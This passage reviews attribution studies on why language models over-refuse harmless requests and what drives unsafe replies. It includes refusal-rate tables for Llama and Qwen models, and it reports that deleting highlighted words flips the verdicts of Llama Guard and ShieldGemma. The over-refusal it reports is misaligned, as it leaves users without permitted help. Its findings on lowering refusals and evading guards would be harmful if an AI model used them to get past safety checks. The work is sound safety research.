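Pu and colleagues found that language models from the same family often had similar trigger words, and that words related to theft or insults ranked highly across families. This could mean that the models share shortcuts, but the classifiers trained to imitate them would probably have had some triggers in common anyway, because they all started from the same pretrained network, DeBERTa, and learned from prompts drawn from the same two datasets. Training several classifiers with different seeds for each language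 model would show how much of the similarity comes from the language models.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared three attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts in which annotators had marked the words likely to cause a refusal. SHAP matched the marked words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76, and masking one token at a time with 0.71. These scores measure agreement with the annotators' expectations. Masking tests a word's effect on the model most directly, so its low score may mean that some refusals depended on words the annotators hadn't marked.

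They then tried to reduce needless refusals in four Llama models by acting on the words SHAP had flagged. The table shows the percentage of prompts that two of the models answered.

| Change | Llama-2-13B, harmless | Llama-2-13B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 28.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Instruction to ignore the words | 92.1 | 30.5 | 93.0 | 71.0 |
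| Prompt rephrased to avoid them | 97.5 | 32.0 | 98.7 | 70.0 |
| Less attention to the words | 96.4 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 |

Every change made both models answer more harmless prompts, so the flagged words may well have contributed to the refusals. Rephrasing had the largest effect, but it changes more than the flagged words. Yuan and colleagues don't report the effect of making a model ignore other words from the same prompt. The models also answered more harmful prompts, most noticeably when Llama-2-13B's attention to the flagged words was reduced. Tasawong and colleagues found the same trade-off when they corrected WildGuard.

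### Background, question and instruction words

Attribution can also compare whole parts of a request. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, argue that language models judge requests by alarming language and neglect the consequences of answering. Each of their 600 test requests combines an alarming or innocent background sentence with a dangerous or harmless question, so a harmless question may follow an alarming background.

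Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of about 4,000 examples: one with reasoning about consequences, one with ordinary safety reasoning, and one with answers but no reasoning. They computed gradient times input for the first six generated tokens and summed the scores over the background and over the question. The question had a clearly higher positive score only in the model trained on reasoning about consequences. Scores in the other two models and the original were more balanced or negative. Wu and colleagues present these results as a heatmap and conclude that the model trained on consequences had learned to focus on the question.

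The models' behaviour supports this conclusion only weakly.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| Trained without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| Trained on safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained on consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |

These rates are for requests in which either the background or the question seems harmful, but not both. The model trained on consequences did slightly better than the one trained on safety reasoning, but the gap is small compared with the difference in their attributions. It also refused twice as many harmless questions as the original model, which is hard to explain if its attention had shifted from alarming backgrounds to the questions.

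The choice of output may explain some of this. A model trained to reason probably starts with its reasoning, whereas the original model can start with an answer or a refusal, so attributions for the first six tokens may not be comparable between the two. A direct test would keep the question fixed, replace only the background, and compare how often each model changes its decision. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution analysis is limited to surface correlations.

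*First Token Matters* has a similar difficulty. Its IG scores for the logit difference between "Okay" and "Sorry" cover reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models, on harmful prompts from a public benchmark. The researchers sorted the words into instruction words and formatting, such as "Write", and harmful words, such as "bomb". They then divided the highest score among the first group by the highest score among the second:

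$$\eta = \frac{\max(\text{scores of instruction words and formatting})}{\max(\text{scores of harmful words})}$$

| Model | $\eta$, prompts eventually refused | $\eta$, prompts answered harmfully | Rank of first harmful word, refused | Rank of first harmful word, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 1.87 | 2.19 | 5.32 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning | 3.28 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 3.72 |

*First Token Matters* interprets its results to mean that reasoning models detect the harmful words, which rank higher than in the ordinary models, but that instruction words dominate the first step.

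For the reasoning models, though, the ratio barely differs between prompts they eventually refuse (3.28) and those they answer harmfully (3.50). This is less surprising because these models nearly always begin with a word like "Okay", even when they refuse later, so the logit difference reflects how they start reasoning rather than what they finally decide.

The comparison between the two types of model is also uneven, because the researchers explained "Okay" minus "Sorry" for the reasoning models and "Sorry" minus "Okay" for the ordinary ones. If the scores keep their signs, the highest scores belong to words that favour "Okay" in the reasoning models and "Sorry" in the ordinary ones. Instruction words would plausibly favour compliance and harmful words refusal, so the reversed target alone could raise $\eta$ for the reasoning models. Using the same difference for both types would remove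 this problem.

The follow-up experiments change the first generated token and leave the instruction words in place. To test those words, an auditor could replace "Write a detailed tutorial on" with a plain question about the same subject and see whether the final decision changes.

### An attribution model trained on removals

The attribution network in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, which looks for the messages and passages that led a chatbot to an unsafe reply, learns from the effects of changing the text. Its training labels come from controlled replacements:

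1. Take a conversation that ended in an unsafe reply, and have a judge model score how unsafe the reply is.
2. Replace one user message, or a passage in it, with neutral text such as "the general topic being discussed".
3. Let the chatbot answer again while the other user messages stay the same.
4. Record the fall in the unsafe score, $\Delta = u_{\text{original}} - u_{\text{replaced}}$.

A drop in the score of at least 0.40 counts as strong evidence that the text mattered, and a drop of 0.25 to 0.40 counts as weak evidence. Replacements of surrounding text that change the score by less than 0.15 provide negative examples. The researchers discarded a trial if rerunning the original conversation didn't reproduce the stored replies, because chance variation could then look like an effect.

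The network learns to predict these labels from the conversation, so its scores, unlike those of IG, estimate the effect of replacing the text.

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 15 per cent of user words and had the chatbot continue the conversation again. Of 99 conversations that otherwise ended in an unsafe reply, 84.3 per cent now ended safely. Deleting the same number of random words made 49.5 per cent end safely, and deleting words from a list of alarming terms made 33.5 per cent end safely. Since the random deletions show that many unsafe replies disappear after almost any damage to the conversation, the method itself accounts for only the remaining difference of about 35 percentage points.

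Its performance comes mostly from finding the right messages. In a separate test on the network's own verdicts, deleting the highlighted words changed 48.4 per cent of them from unsafe to safe, compared with 44.0 per cent when random passages were deleted from the same messages.

The comparison with gradients covers test conversations that had a stored unsafe reply. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the responsible text above the rest.

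| Method | Average precision, messages | Top message correct | Average precision, passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on removals | 91.5% | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| Gradient times input | 83.1% | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| IG | 76.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

Both gradient methods were again close to chance on passages, where random ranking would score about 82.4 per cent because most of the text counted as evidence. Gradient times input was noticeably better than IG at finding messages. The trained network had an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of replacement that defined the right answers. The researchers didn't delete the words that the gradient methods ranked highest and rerun the conversations, so the difference in practical effect is unknown.

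Deleting the highlighted words also changed the verdicts of guard models that were not used in the training. On conversations from another dataset, it changed 50.6 per cent of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts to safe, compared with 17.7 per cent when random words were deleted. For ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, the figures were 28.7 and 15.2 per cent.

However, the attribution network can learn shortcuts of its own. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered its F1 score for finding responsible messages from 61.9 to 46.9, which suggests that it relies partly on wording. It also highlighted at least one message in 42.2 per cent of harmless conversations designed to be difficult.

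An attribution method that takes only the conversation as input can't detect a feature particular to one guard, because it highlights the same words whichever guard an auditor is examining. Yet guards can differ widely in what they flag. Llama Guard flagged 926 of the harmful conversations in a second dataset and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029, with only 255 in common. To find out why they disagree, the auditor would have to delete the highlighted words and compare the effect on each guard.

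### How the studies checked their findings

The table lists the checks on the attributed words or passages. A new test set counts as one only if it tests the cue that the attribution highlighted.

| Study | Method | Networks | Deletion or replacement | Retraining | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Avci | IG penalty | One design, 5 runs | Identity words swapped | With the penalty | Templates |
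| Kennedy and colleagues | SOC penalty | BERT on two datasets, 10 runs each | Masking is part of the method | With the penalty | News articles |
| Purohit and colleagues | SOC penalty | BERT on the same two datasets | Masking is part of the method | Benefit repeated on one dataset | News articles |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 variants | 5 models | Identity words swapped | With penalties | Second comment dataset |
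| Pu and colleagues | IG divided by frequency | 25 imitating classifiers | No | No | New prompts, no control words |
| Yuan and colleagues | SHAP, IG, masking | 1 for the comparison, 4 for the remedies | Words avoided or ignored, no control words | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Gradient times input | 1 model and 3 fine-tuned versions | No | Different training data only | No |
| *First Token Matters* | IG | Two types of model | No | No | No |
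| *Beyond Unsafe Detection* | Network trained on removals | 1 attribution network | Yes, with random deletions | No | Other conversations and guards |

Where these studies retrained a classifier, they did so to test a remedy, not to compare attributions between seeds.
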